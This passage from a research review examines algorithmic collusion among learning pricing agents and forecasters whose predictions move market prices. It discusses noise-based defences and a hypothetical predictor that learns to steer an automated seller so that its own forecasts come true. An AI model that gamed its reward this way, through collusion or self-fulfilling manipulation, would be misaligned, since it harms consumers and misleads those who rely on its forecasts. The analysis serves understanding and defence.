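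Algorithms can still learn to coordinate when noise hides what a rival is doing, though the coordination may be weaker. *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) describes two Q-learning firms that choose how much to produce and see only the resulting price. Demand is randomly high or low, so a low price may mean that the rival produced more or that demand was weak. The firms still learned to limit production and to respond to low prices with temporary price wars. Weak demand sometimes triggered these price wars even though the rival had not produced more. The firms' profits were lower when the price revealed less about the rival's output.

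A predictor that sees only the closing price is in a similar position. The firms took hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. Calzolari and colleagues point out that some financial markets could provide millions of periods in a few weeks, though periods so close together may contain much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

*Too Noisy to Collude?* (Zhang, 2025) models a regulator that requires random noise in the data used by firms' shared pricing software. The firms use this software to estimate demand for each other's products. The noise slows their convergence on a common high price, but too much of it distorts prices enough to harm honest firms and their customers. Zhang calculates a range of noise levels that would slow convergence without causing that harm. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its model is mathematical, with no trained algorithms. Because the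 model assumes that firms coordinate by repeatedly averaging their price proposals, it can't show whether an algorithm learning from its own profits would adapt to the noise.

The effect of noise on the automated seller depends on where it enters. Suppose the owner picks a new threshold at random between 0 and 1 each morning. The program then sells with probability p after a forecast of p, and the response curve becomes f(p) = 0.3 + 0.6p, the same as for a hundred programs with evenly spread thresholds. Comparing forecasts of 0.3 and 0.5 now takes about 270 cases of each instead of 7, so discovering the influence takes much longer.

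But the random threshold also makes the curve smoother, so a predictor that searches in small steps could drift to 1 instead of staying at 0.3, as it does when the threshold is fixed.

Adding random noise to the published forecast would be a poor defence if the noise were large enough to push the forecast across a fixed threshold, because it would help a learner identify the forecast's effect on the automated seller. Independent random prices help competing sellers reach the competitive price by correcting a mistaken belief about demand. But the belief that forecasts affect the automated seller is correct, so better evidence would strengthen it.

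### Forecasters whose forecasts move the price

A few experiments have put forecasters in automated markets, but to study different questions. In *Machine Spirits*, language models forecast the price of an asset, and a fixed equation calculates the price from the participants' forecasts, so higher forecasts raise the price. The equation acts much like a machine consumer. The models' earnings fall with the square of their forecast error, reaching zero at an error of 7.

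*Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) uses a similar scoring rule over 50 rounds. A perfect forecast earns 1,300 points, and an error of 1 lowers the score by about 27. The models receive the history of prices and their own forecasts as text through OpenAI's API. They can adjust to what they read, but unlike in outcome-based training, the points don't update the models themselves.

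Even with such training, this kind of market would be a weak test of the incentive to make events more predictable. If the random part of the price is equally large at every price level, all self-fulfilling forecasts have the same expected squared error, so a forecaster gains nothing by choosing one over another, unlike in the automated seller's market.

*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) studies something closer to a complete training loop. Neural networks learn to forecast an asset's payoff and trade automatically on their forecasts, which changes the asset's price. They then retrain on the new price history. After six rounds of joint retraining, wider use of the more capable networks had made the current price 12.4% more useful to an outside observer with limited computing capacity and 6.8% less useful to one with advanced tools. An investor's benefit from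 upgrading to a more capable network had fallen by 44%.

When Shimao retrained the networks using the same random market disturbances in each round, several of their coefficients stabilised, but with fresh data they kept drifting. The experiment shows that automated trading on forecasts can change both the data and the value of better forecasting. But Shimao measured the information in prices and didn't test whether any network had learned to choose its forecasts for their effect on the market.
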